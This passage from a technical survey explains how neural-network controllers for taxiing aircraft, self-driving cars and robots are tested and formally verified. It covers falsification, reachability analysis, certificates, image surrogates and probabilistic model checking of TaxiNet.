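The plane must get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the run ends at 30 seconds. The robustness value is 1.5 minus the plane's largest distance from the centreline, in metres, between seconds 10 and 30. A value of −30 means that the plane was more than 30 metres from the centreline at some point in that period.

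The Scenic program varied the plane's position along and across the runway, its direction, the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, the type of cloud and the amount of rain. Two thirds of the scenes had no rain, and the rest had rain with only the cloud types compatible with it. The ranges were narrow enough that the plane could always reach the centreline in time.

The team simulated more than 4,000 random scenes. TaxiNet satisfied the formula in only 55.2% of them, and in 9.1% the plane left the runway. Failures were so common that the search did not need an active sampler. These percentages reflect the program's mix of scenes, in which dawn is as common as noon and the plane often starts well off the line, so they are not failure rates for ordinary taxiing.

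Fremont and colleagues plotted the robustness value against each parameter to find out what was going wrong. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. The aircraft also veered off the runway when it started around 1,350 to 1,500 metres along. The airport map shows that another runway crosses there, and the crossing hides the centreline and edge markings in the pictures.

The third pattern was harder to explain. Under a clear sky, TaxiNet did well at noon and poorly between 2 and 3 pm, although the afternoon pictures were bright and sharp. The team compared pictures and noticed that the plane's own shadow enters the frame shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. To test whether the shadow was responsible, they fixed the plane's position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, once with X-Plane drawing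 shadows and once without. Without shadows, the afternoon swings in performance disappeared.

They also reran the counterexamples with the true errors in place of the network's estimates, the same idealisation as the always-right classifier in the braking study. Every run then satisfied the formula, so the failures came from the network's mistakes. A controller that tolerated larger estimation errors might still have satisfied the formula in some of the runs, even with the network's estimates.

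### Did the falsifying scenes improve the network?

The team then retrained the network in several ways and repeated the closed-loop tests. They trained three versions from scratch, each on a training set as large as the original. For the last three rows of the table, they took the network trained on random scenes, enlarged its training data by 20% and trained it further.

| Training pictures | Runs that satisfied the formula | Runs that left the runway |
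|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread (Halton) scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |
| Random scenes, plus 20% more random scenes | 85% | not reported |
| Random scenes, plus 20% failures found by the cross-entropy sampler | 82% | not reported |
| Random scenes, plus 20% pictures of the runway crossing | 73% | not reported |

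Most of the improvement came from ordinary data. Training on random scenes raised the success rate by 27 percentage points and removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. Part of the reason must be that the same Scenic program generated the new training images and the tests, so the network had trained on the conditions it was tested in. The 82% success rate is therefore little evidence of how the network would perform at another airport.

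Training on pictures chosen because the system failed on them gave mixed results. The version trained with extra weight on the crossing and the start of the runway had the highest success rate, but its plane still typically strayed several metres from the line at the crossing. On the rest of the runway, it did worse than the versions trained on random or evenly spread scenes. When the team added pictures to an existing training set, failure cases gave worse results than the same number of ordinary pictures, and pictures of the crossing made the network worse.

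The paper gives one result per training recipe, so gaps of two or three points could be due to chance, but the fall to 73% is hard to explain that way. In *VERIFAI*, Dreossi and colleagues had called adding counterexamples to the training data an effective way to improve a model, but the evidence they cited was about an image detector. The taxiing study measured the whole loop. In that setting, an engineer who retrains on counterexamples needs to check whether the same number of ordinary pictures would have done better.

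All of this work took place in the X-Plane simulator. The best version still failed in 14% of runs, far too many for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy. Plane shadows and runway intersections also exist at real airports, so these failures could plausibly occur there, but the study did not test whether they happen with a real camera.

### From the simulator to the test track

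In a companion study, *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked simulated failures on a real vehicle, a Lincoln MKZ running Baidu's open-source self-driving system, Apollo 3.5. They used laser scans and photographs to build a detailed simulated copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California.

In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, stops halfway and then walks on. The Scenic program varied how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 seconds). The property was $\mathbf{G}(dist>2.5)$, where $dist$ is the distance in metres between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, and its side is 0.95 metres away.

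VerifAI ran 1,294 simulated tests, and 2% of them violated the property. From these the team picked seven tests for the track. F1 and F2 had failed. M1, M2 and M3 had passed but had parameters close to those of failing tests. S1 and S2 had passed, and so had the tests around them. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. The team repeated each test two to five times, for 23 runs in all:

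| Test | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

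Of the eight track runs of tests that had failed in simulation, five (62.5%) were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of tests that had passed, 14 (93.3%) were safe. So the simulator results were informative about safety on the track. If they had been unrelated to the track results and the runs were independent, the chance of at least five of the six unsafe runs coming from failing tests would have been below 1%.

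The percentages are very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for the 62.5% is about 24% to 91%, and all the runs are of one manoeuvre at one intersection. The percentages also depend on which tests were chosen. A second group of simulated failures, with long waits before the pedestrian set off, was harder to stage with the track equipment, and both failing tests came from the first group.

The smallest distance in the collision was 2.06 metres, while a run of F2 reached 1.58 metres without contact. The formula measures from the centres, and a car is longer than it is wide, so a pedestrian at its side can be closer to its centre than one in front of the bumper. The robustness value therefore ranks these two runs in the wrong order.

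### Why the track and the simulator disagreed

One cause was the dummy's platform, which could not start automatically after a set delay, so a person watched a countdown and started it by hand. In M3, the pedestrian set off about half a second earlier than in F1, though it hesitated for a much shorter time. Small timing errors may be enough to turn a pass into a near miss. Fremont and colleagues list other possible causes: errors in the car's starting position, incomplete simulated physics, differences between real and simulated sensor data, and the different computers that ran Apollo.

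The researchers simulated each of four recorded track runs five times, using the run's actual timings, to measure the gap without the timing error. They compared the car's paths with the *Skorokhod distance*, which measures the worst mismatch between two timed paths and counts a shift of one metre or of one second as 1. The average distance between the real path and its simulations was between 5 and 11. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly.

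A verdict from the simulator also holds on the road if the Skorokhod distance between simulation and reality has a small enough known bound, much as a robustness margin protects against small shifts in a signal. The passing tests in the table had simulated margins of at most 3.45 metres, less than the smallest measured gap. The simulator could therefore help choose which real-world tests to run, but it could not replace them.

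The five simulations of a single run also differed from each other by about 1 to 4 on the same scale. The simulator is deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Running only one simulation per test may therefore give a misleading verdict even about the simulated car.

Fremont and colleagues then replayed the logs of the six unsafe runs to look for causes. Before the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it detected the pedestrian but wrongly predicted that they would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. Testing the perception network alone could have caught at most the first problem.

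Track tests are also slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs, one-fiftieth as many as in simulation.

### Ruling out safe cases before the search

Researchers have since tried to reduce the computation needed for the simulated part of the search. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) starts from the branches of a control program. A program with four branches that runs 30 times can take $4^{30}$ paths, about a billion billion. For each branch, the method computes the lowest and highest commands the branch can give. It then uses a neural network that imitates the physical system to compute a *reachable set*, which encloses all the states these commands could lead to. From that set, it computes lower and upper bounds on the robustness value.

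If the lower bound is above zero, every run that begins with those branches is safe, and the method drops them all at once. If zero lies between the bounds, the method analyzes one step further ahead. S-TaLiRo, an ordinary falsification tool, searches the remaining runs. Tsujio and colleagues report that this cut the time needed to find violations by up to 98.27%.

The method assumes a known bound on the imitation network's error, and dropping a branch is justified only if that bound holds. The two test systems, a water tank and a car engine, are Simulink models with controllers a few lines long. The learned part is the model of the physics, and neither system has a camera. A classifier that outputs yes or no at every step also creates a tree of branches, so the same pruning might help in a search over sequences of labels, but the paper does not test this.

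### Robots that follow written instructions

Many recent robots use a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that takes camera pictures and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements. Developers usually score these models by the share of tasks they complete. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added STL formulas to two existing simulated test suites, one with tabletop tasks and one with kitchen tasks, and scored 24 models. The formulas set limits such as 200 newtons for contact forces, 15 degrees for the tilt of a carried object and 5 millimetres for the movement of objects the robot should leave alone.

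Fifteen models completed more than 90% of the tabletop tasks, but 18% to 28% of their runs broke at least one limit. In the kitchen, 38% to 56% of each model's successful runs broke at least one. These percentages depend on the limits, which Fan and colleagues took from safety standards, hardware specifications and similar references. They do not present the limits as certified safety thresholds.

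Each violation is also divided by a fixed scale for its formula and capped at 1, so that violations measured in newtons, degrees and millimetres can be compared. For contact force, the limit and the scale are both 200 newtons, so a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 500 newtons scores 1. In another experiment, training on the safety verdicts raised one model's share of safe runs from 85.0% to 90.8%.

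This is scoring rather than falsification, because the tool evaluates only the runs that the test suites prescribe and does not search for worse ones. The same is true of the tool in *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026), which computes robustness values for robots in nine simulation environments. Both tools read forces and positions directly from the simulator. Fan and colleagues ran only a small pilot with a real robot arm. They labelled its runs from video and again found tasks that the robot completed unsafely.

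### Searching inside a learned world model

A *world model* is a neural network that predicts what a robot's cameras will show next, given the robot's actions. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained one only on normal runs, so that high uncertainty in its predictions would signal something unusual. They tested it on recordings of a real two-armed robot plugging in cables in a data centre, where the usual failure is a dropped cable. It classified 92.0% of test runs correctly on average, and in one recorded failure its uncertainty rose sharply before the cable fell.

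The data are real, but there were only 16 test runs, seven normal and nine failed. A technician steered the robot remotely, so these are not failures of a learned controller. The method flags whatever differs from its training data, without using a temporal-logic formula or searching for failures. Ward and colleagues warn that it could flag a harmless change of background colour.

*StressDream* (2026) comes closer to falsification. A video world model turns random noise into a prediction, and the method adjusts this noise (921,600 numbers in the driving example) until the predicted video shows a bad outcome described in words, such as a collision. This also avoids the problem of searching over pixels, since the world model keeps the video plausible. The search does not produce outcomes that are impossible under the world model, such as sweets spilling from a closed bag. *DreamTest* (2026)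 uses a world model in place of the simulator to reduce computation, predicting which starting conditions will make a trained agent fail.

Both depend on world models predicting failures correctly. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) found that the predictions of four released models changed little when the robot's actions changed, and that the models often predicted success for actions that had failed when the researchers carried them out.

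Training on more failures helps, but how much depends on which failures are used. *World Models Dream of Success* describes a repair that alters the actions in successful demonstrations, runs the altered versions to see which fail, and trains the model on the results. Training on these failures helped the model distinguish success from failure far better than training on an equal number from the robot's own attempts. On a physical robot arm, a model trained only on successes showed 90% of failures as successes. The repair reduced this to 33%, so a search inside the repaired model could still miss about a third of failures.

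## When can the absence of violations be proved?

Falsification tries one run at a time, whereas a proof has to cover infinitely many runs at once. *Reachability analysis* does this by moving whole sets of states through the closed loop instead of single states. Starting from the set of permitted states, the tool repeats three steps:

1. It bounds the network's output over the whole set, for example "the deceleration is somewhere between 4 and 5".
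2. It pushes the set and that range of outputs through the dynamics. The result is a new set that contains every state the system could be in one time step later.
3. It checks whether the new set overlaps the unsafe states.

If no overlap occurs up to the time limit, no run of the model violates the property, because every run stays inside the computed sets. An overlap usually means "unknown" rather than "unsafe", because the computed sets also contain states that the system cannot reach.

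### How the error grows

Suppose a car starts 26 metres from an obstacle at a speed between 8 and 10 metres per second. Once a second, a small network reads the speed and sets the deceleration to half that number, so the speed halves every second. As a simplification, the distance shrinks each second by the speed at the start of that second. The property is $\mathbf{G}_{[0,4]}(d>5)$, which means the distance $d$ stays above 5 metres for four seconds.

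| Time | True speeds (m/s) | Computed speeds | True distances (m) | Computed distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 | 26 | 26 |
| 1 s | 4 to 5 | 3 to 6 | 16 to 18 | 16 to 18 |
| 2 s | 2 to 2.5 | 0 to 4.5 | 11 to 14 | 10 to 15 |
| 3 s | 1 to 1.25 | 0 to 4.5 | 8.5 to 12 | 5.5 to 15 |
| 4 s | 0.5 to 0.63 | 0 to 4.5 | 7.25 to 11 | 1 to 15 |

The problem first appears in the speed after one second. Interval arithmetic subtracts a deceleration of 4 to 5 from a speed of 8 to 10 and gets 3 to 6. The 6 pairs the fastest car with the weakest braking, which cannot happen because the fastest car brakes hardest. The next step starts from this inflated range and inflates it again. After four seconds, the computed distance could be as low as 1 metre, so the proof fails even though the car would never come closer than 6 metres.

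The same loss occurs inside the network. Suppose that one neuron outputs $x$ and another $1-x$, for an input $x$ between 0 and 1, and the last layer adds them. Interval arithmetic gives a sum between 0 and 2, but the sum is always 1. Modern verifiers therefore use *linear bounds*, which express each neuron's limits as straight-line functions of the input, so $x$ and $-x$ cancel. These bounds are exact for a network's linear layers and lose precision only at its nonlinear ones (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026, *Closing the Loop*).

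Tighter bounds take longer to compute. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) timed four methods on a small braking system with a camera. For each box of starting states, plain intervals took 0.13 seconds and gave a range of robustness values that averaged 1.96 wide. Linear bounds took 1.9 seconds and narrowed the range to 0.62, while the tightest method took 149 seconds and narrowed it to 0.21.

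### Splitting, unrolling and working backwards

*Splitting* cuts the starting set into smaller pieces and analyses each one separately. In the example, halving the range of starting speeds raises the lowest computed distance at four seconds from 1 metre to 4.1 metres. Cutting the range into quarters raises it to 5.7 metres, which is enough for a proof. The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of state variables. Halving every range once gives 4 pieces for two variables and 16 for four.

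Geng and colleagues therefore split one variable at a time. If a box seems safe but the bounds are too loose to prove it, they run quick simulations to find the variable whose split most changes the controller's later commands. In one of their test systems, a cart balances a pole. A single picture does not show the cart's speed, but the speed affects where the cart appears in later pictures, so splitting it helps. After 800 seconds, their rule left 8.2% of the starting set undecided, compared with 21.9% when they halved every variable.

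*Unrolling* joins several rounds of the loop into one calculation before computing any bounds. In the example, the distance after four seconds is $26-1.875\,v_0$, where $v_0$ is the starting speed. One interval calculation on that formula gives exactly 7.25 to 11 metres. A real network has no such simple formula, but a verifier that analyses several joined copies of the network and the dynamics can still account for faster cars braking harder. Each extra step makes the joined network larger and harder to analyse.

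*Backward analysis* starts from the unsafe states and computes which earlier states could lead to them. The car in the example can be within 5 metres of the obstacle after four seconds only if its starting distance was at most $5+1.875\,v_0$. For speeds up to 10 metres per second, this limit is at most 23.75 metres, so a car that starts at 26 metres is safe.

### From sets of states to temporal formulas

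Papers on verification often state the requirement as *reach-avoid*: every run must reach a goal set and never enter an unsafe set. With a limit of $T$ on the time, this is a bounded temporal formula:

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,T]}\,goal\ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\,\neg unsafe$$

For a braking car, the goal is a speed of zero and the unsafe set is a distance of zero or less. Some braking studies require instead that the distance not reach zero before the speed does, written $\neg unsafe\ \mathbf{U}_{[0,T]}\ goal$. The two formulas agree as long as a car that stops short of the obstacle stays there.

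A tool can handle other STL formulas by applying the robustness rules to ranges instead of single numbers. Geng and colleagues compute the lowest and highest values of each comparison over the reachable set, then combine them using minima and maxima. The computed distances in the table give a robustness value between −4 and 10. This range includes zero, so the result is inconclusive, as it would be in *RampoNN*, even though the true range of 2.25 to 6 is entirely positive.

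Ranges also lose the connections between the parts of a formula. Take "the car is more than 10 metres away or slower than 4 metres per second". Every reachable state might satisfy this even though the computed box has a corner, near and fast, where both parts fail. Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, avoid treating the parts separately by turning the formula itself into a neural network. This is possible because the robustness rules need little more than minima and maxima, and a common type of neuron can compute both. The neuron is the *ReLU*, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones:

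$$\min(a,b)=a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),\qquad \max(a,b)=b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$$

For distances of 7 and 6 metres, the first identity gives $7-\mathrm{ReLU}(1)=6$. Nested operators add further layers. If the controller and the model of the physics are also ReLU networks, joining them to the formula's network gives a single network that takes the starting state as input and outputs the robustness value. The system satisfies the formula if that output is positive for every permitted starting state, which existing network verifiers can check.

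The joined network needs a copy of the loop for every time step, so it becomes very large over long horizons. A ReLU network can also rarely represent the physical dynamics exactly. If an engineer uses one as an approximation, the proof covers only the approximation, and the engineer has to bound the remaining error separately.

### Proofs with no time limit

A reachability calculation can sometimes prove an "always" property over unbounded time. If the computed set of states comes to contain all its own successors, no later state can lie outside it.

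Another way is to find a function of the state, called a *certificate*, that proves the property in a single step. In the braking example, $d-2v$ is such a function. Each second, the distance and twice the speed both fall by $v$, so $d-2v$ never changes. It is at least 6 for every permitted start, so the distance is always at least 6 metres plus twice the speed, which proves $\mathbf{G}(d>5)$.

Guessing such a function is hard for realistic systems. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a way to learn it. An engineer first writes a *proof rule*, the conditions a function must meet to prove the property. A learner then fits a neural network to those conditions at sampled states. A solver for logical formulas over real numbers looks for any state, sampled or not, at which a condition fails. If it finds one, the learner adds that state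 to its samples and refits the network. If no such state exists, the fitted network is a valid certificate.

The conditions on a certificate function depend on the property. For "always", the function must define a set of safe states that no run leaves. For "eventually", it must have a lowest value and fall by at least a fixed amount at every step until the system reaches the goal. Since the function cannot fall forever, the system must reach the goal. In the example, the speed itself can serve as this function for "the speed eventually drops below 1 metre per second", because it falls by at least 0.5 metres per second each second until then. For systems with random disturbances, the conditions apply to the function's expected value, and the certificate can bound a probability.

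If the learner finds no certificate, the property may still hold, because most proof rules give conditions that are sufficient but not necessary. The solver needs a complete mathematical description of the system. Abate lists scaling up among the main tasks ahead. He mentions a variant that omits the solver and reuses the training samples to give a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

### Why a proof about the network alone is not enough

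Much of the research on neural-network verification examines a network by itself, outside its control loop. A common test case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Researchers compressed the huge rule table of an early version by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small neural networks. One property in the literature requires the network to command a turn whenever the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A verifier can check this from the network alone, but the result does not show whether the turn comes early enough or what the network will command a second later.

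Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every order, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. They also rounded each state to a grid before passing it to the networks, so that running the networks on a finite list of grid points covered every case. They divided the near-collisions, in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other, into 1.27 million groups. From each group they worked backwards, one second at a time, to see whether the encounter could have begun with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range.

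The analysis usually found such a path within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks and no rounding, the aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other. In one encounter, a slow aircraft began turning as soon as the intruder came into range, but this was too late. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the system steered it back. Checking single outputs cannot rule out either failure, because both depend on how the aircraft moves between one order and the next.

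Random simulation was a poor substitute for this search. With the two aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 near-collisions on average. Even in 150 million encounters, no near-collision involved an avoiding aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward analysis found one at 882 feet per second.

Bak and Tran proved safety under narrower conditions. For an avoiding aircraft that flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It applies to the networks with rounded inputs, so a real aircraft would have to round its inputs in the same way. It also checks the separation between the aircraft only once a second, so it could miss a near-collision between checks. For example, two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,000 feet per second cross a circle 1,000 feet wide in half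 a second. Bak and Tran note that slightly enlarging the sets would extend the method to continuous time.

### Replacing the camera

The ACAS Xu networks take a few numbers as input. When the input comes from a camera, the analysis needs the set of all images that could arise from a set of states, and nobody has a formula for that set of images on a real road.

In a simple enough scene, geometry can supply a model of the camera's images. Mitra and colleagues describe an aircraft-landing study that models a pinhole camera and the outline of the runway. A driving study they review builds its road scene out of triangles. The study divides the car's possible positions into regions from which the camera takes an identical picture, and follows each region through the loop separately. The largest scenes had up to 800 triangle edges and took about an hour to analyse. A later version of the method,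 which treats whole sets of pictures together, scales much better, but it still needs a geometric description of the scene.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to draw the pictures instead. They used a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which two networks are trained against each other. One, the generator, produces pictures, and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator's input is the state of the system plus a few extra numbers, the *latent variables*, which account for differences between pictures taken in the same state. After training, the generator serves as a *perception surrogate*, a stand-in for the camera and the scene. Joining it to the controller gives a single network with only a few inputs, which existing verifiers can analyse.

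Katz and colleagues used this to prove safety guarantees for a taxiing aircraft, but they had to use very small images. According to Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Katz and colleagues reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16. Even then, the computed sets were much too large, because the method bounded the steering command before applying the dynamics, which loses the link between state and command, as in the braking example. The method also rounded each reachable set up to whole grid cells.

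Cai and colleagues combined the dynamics and the networks in one calculation and unrolled two steps at a time. For starting positions up to 10 metres from the centreline, the computed set stopped changing after 26 seconds, so the result holds without a time limit. The final set covered 240 grid cells, compared with 661 for the earlier method.

### The 10,000-cell braking benchmark

Cai and colleagues also built a harder test, which other researchers now use as a benchmark. A car approaches a stationary vehicle from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale image, and a second uses that estimate and the true speed to set the brakes 20 times a second. The car must stop before the distance reaches zero. A grid divides the starting states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. This system shares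 little except the task with the Simulink car in the falsification study by Dreossi and colleagues, which had a radar and a binary classifier.

Simulation found crashes from 3,463 of the cells. Working one step at a time, the verifier could not prove any of the other cells safe, not even those with an almost stationary car 60 metres away, because it rounds the reachable set up to whole cells. At 0.3 metres per second, a car covers 1.5 centimetres in one step, but after rounding, it might already be in the next cell, 60 centimetres closer. Over many steps, this error extends the set to the obstacle. Cai and colleagues proved 2,669 cells safe by unrolling three steps, leaving 3,868 undecided.

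Running the controller 5 times a second instead of 20 reduced the undecided share from 38.7% to 3.5%, because the car then moves further between roundings. The slower controller also crashed from 4.4% more cells. Tuning a system to make it provable can therefore make it slightly less safe.

The latent variables of a GAN also loosen the bounds. They have no clear physical meaning, so the verifier has to allow their full range at every step. Geng and colleagues removed them by using a *deterministic world model*, which generates exactly one image for each state. They trained it to match the real image, with extra weight on the pixels that influence the controller, and to make the controller give the same command as it would for the real image. On four small systems, the resulting ranges of robustness values were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

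The camera and controller networks still caused most of the remaining error, between 67% and 78% on average. In Geng and colleagues' own braking problem, which is separate from the 10,000-cell benchmark and also varies the strength of the brakes, 55.55% of starting states remained undecided after 800 seconds. A model with one picture per state also cannot represent the same road in different light, so a proof that uses it covers only one appearance of each scene.

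*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the variation but ties it to a physical quantity. In its colour version of the braking benchmark, the only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The proof allows the height to change by any amount within this range from one image to the next, so it includes sequences of sun heights that the car could never meet. It does not cover rain or other traffic.

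Their verification procedure combines the techniques described above. It first simulates thousands of starts in each cell to look for crashes. For the remaining cells, it computes forward bounds, splits cells that are still undecided, tries unrolling, and finally works backwards from the obstacle. The table compares the results. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor.

| Surrogate and method | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
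|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | see below |
| Same GAN, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

On the grey benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues resolved every cell. Backward analysis proved 3,774 of them safe, more than the other techniques combined, and unrolling proved only three. About 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours went to cells that the earlier method had left undecided. Akinwande and colleagues say that the earlier method took 374 GPU-hours, but Cai and colleagues report this figure for a controller that runs 10 times a second, so it is not directly comparable with the 1,043 GPU-hours.

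In much of the grid, whether a cell is safe doesn't depend on the network. The car in this model slows by 2.5 metres per second squared even without a braking command, and by 7.9 with full braking. By a rough calculation from these constants, about 3,300 cells contain starting states from which even full braking can't stop the car in time. In about 3,800 others, the car stops in time with no braking command. Less braking always leaves this car closer and faster, so those cells are safe whatever the network outputs. Safety depends on the network only in the remaining 2,900 or so, and the proof shows that it brakes well enough in all but about 150 of them. The earlier work proved 2,669 cells safe, fewer than the 3,800 or so that need no braking command.

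### Colour pictures and attention layers

The colour result is incomplete mainly because Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. They estimate that the whole grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours if the remaining cells behave like those of the grey benchmark. They could not verify the original GAN for colour pictures because the problem did not fit into their graphics processor's memory. Cai and colleagues had analysed an easier colour version, in which the controller runs 10 times a second, and left 7.8% of its cells undecided.

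Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the network that estimates the distance. The original contains *attention* layers, which let every part of a picture influence how the network processes every other part. Most current vision and language models use such layers, but verifiers have no efficient way to bound them. To measure the cost, Akinwande and colleagues gave three networks about 10 GPU-hours each on the same group of cells:

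| Distance network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (no attention) | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Original size, with attention | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.166 m |

Of two networks with equal size and accuracy, the one with attention yielded roughly half as many proofs. The largest network was the hardest to verify but estimated the distance more than twice as accurately as the other two. Choosing the easiest network to verify would therefore mean giving up that accuracy. All three networks are tiny by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of whether the method could handle the perception system of a car on sale today.

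### What the surrogate leaves out

Every result on the benchmark concerns a car whose pictures come from a generator. Akinwande and colleagues write that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". They trained and tested their world models on pictures from the driving simulator CARLA, which leaves one gap between the world model and the simulator and another between the simulator and a real road. They also do not claim that their bounds account for rounding errors in computer arithmetic.

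They measured the first gap with a structural-similarity score, which is 1 for identical images. On simulator images held out from the world models' training, the colour world model scored 0.823 and the grey GAN scored 0.449. The benchmark they solved completely therefore uses the less faithful surrogate, the GAN. The score may understate the GAN's fidelity, because its training images, which Cai and colleagues did not publish, may have shown a different scene.

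Even if a generator has a high average score, it may never draw the one kind of picture that the network misreads, and the proof can then succeed while the real car crashes. For taxiing, Katz and colleagues supplied a *recall* measure, which estimates how much of the range of plausible pictures the generator can produce. Geng and colleagues instead compared whole runs. On their braking system, the surrogate's states differed from those in the loop with simulator pictures by 4.45% of the state range on average, and the GAN's differed by 5.26%. The surrogate's much tighter bounds therefore came with only slightly more realistic behaviour.

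As with the track tests, the result would hold for the real car if the gap had a known bound smaller than the proved safety margin. Nobody has established such a bound for these systems. Geng and colleagues leave finding one to future work and suggest a statistical bound, which would hold only with a stated probability.

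## How do measured error rates become a probability of violation?

Developers of image classifiers routinely count how often a network makes each kind of mistake. An engineer can use these counts to estimate the probability that the whole system violates a property, without an image generator or any analysis of the network's internals. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) for TaxiNet, the Boeing taxiing system that Fremont and colleagues tested in simulation.

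### From a table of errors to a Markov chain

Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the plane's position into five bands across the taxiway, each 3.2 metres wide, and its heading into left, straight and right. This gives 15 states. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled pictures and counted its answers in a *confusion matrix*, a table with a row for each true state and a column for each estimate. For the heading, the counts were:

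| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. When the plane is heading straight, the network estimates "straight" with probability 4,748/7,035, or 0.675, "left" with probability 0.304 and "right" with probability 0.021. If $C(s,y)$ is the number of pictures taken in state $s$ for which the network gave estimate $y$, then

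$$\alpha(s,y)=\frac{C(s,y)}{\sum_{y'}C(s,y')}$$

The function $\alpha$ replaces both the camera and the network. The controller $g$ and the dynamics $f$ stay as they are. Several estimates may lead to the same next state, so their probabilities are added:

$$P(s,s')=\sum_{y\,:\,f(s,\,g(y))=s'}\alpha(s,y)$$

These numbers define a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. The general construction comes from *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021).

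Take a plane on the centreline that is heading straight. The controller should do nothing, but it turns right if the network places the plane in the centre and heading left, or left of the centre and not heading right. The network estimates a central position correctly with probability 0.842 and as left of centre with probability 0.010. Păsăreanu and colleagues treat errors in position and heading as independent, so the probability of an unnecessary right turn is

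$$0.842\times 0.304+0.010\times(0.675+0.304)=0.266$$

The same calculation gives 0.121 for an unnecessary left turn and 0.614 for going straight on.

### Asking for a probability

The formulas in earlier sections are true or false of a single trace. *Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) adds an operator $P$ for the probability that a trace from a given state satisfies a formula. For example, $P_{\le 0.01}[\mathbf{F}\,\mathit{off}]$ is true in a state if a plane starting there has at most a 1% chance of ever leaving the taxiway. An engineer can also ask for the number itself:

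$$P_{=?}[\mathbf{F}\,\mathit{off}]$$

This query means "what is the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway?". Programs called probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM and Storm, can answer it. With a limit of $k$ steps, the calculation works backwards from the error state:

$$p_0(s)=0,\qquad p_k(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,p_{k-1}(s'),\qquad p_k(\mathit{off})=1$$

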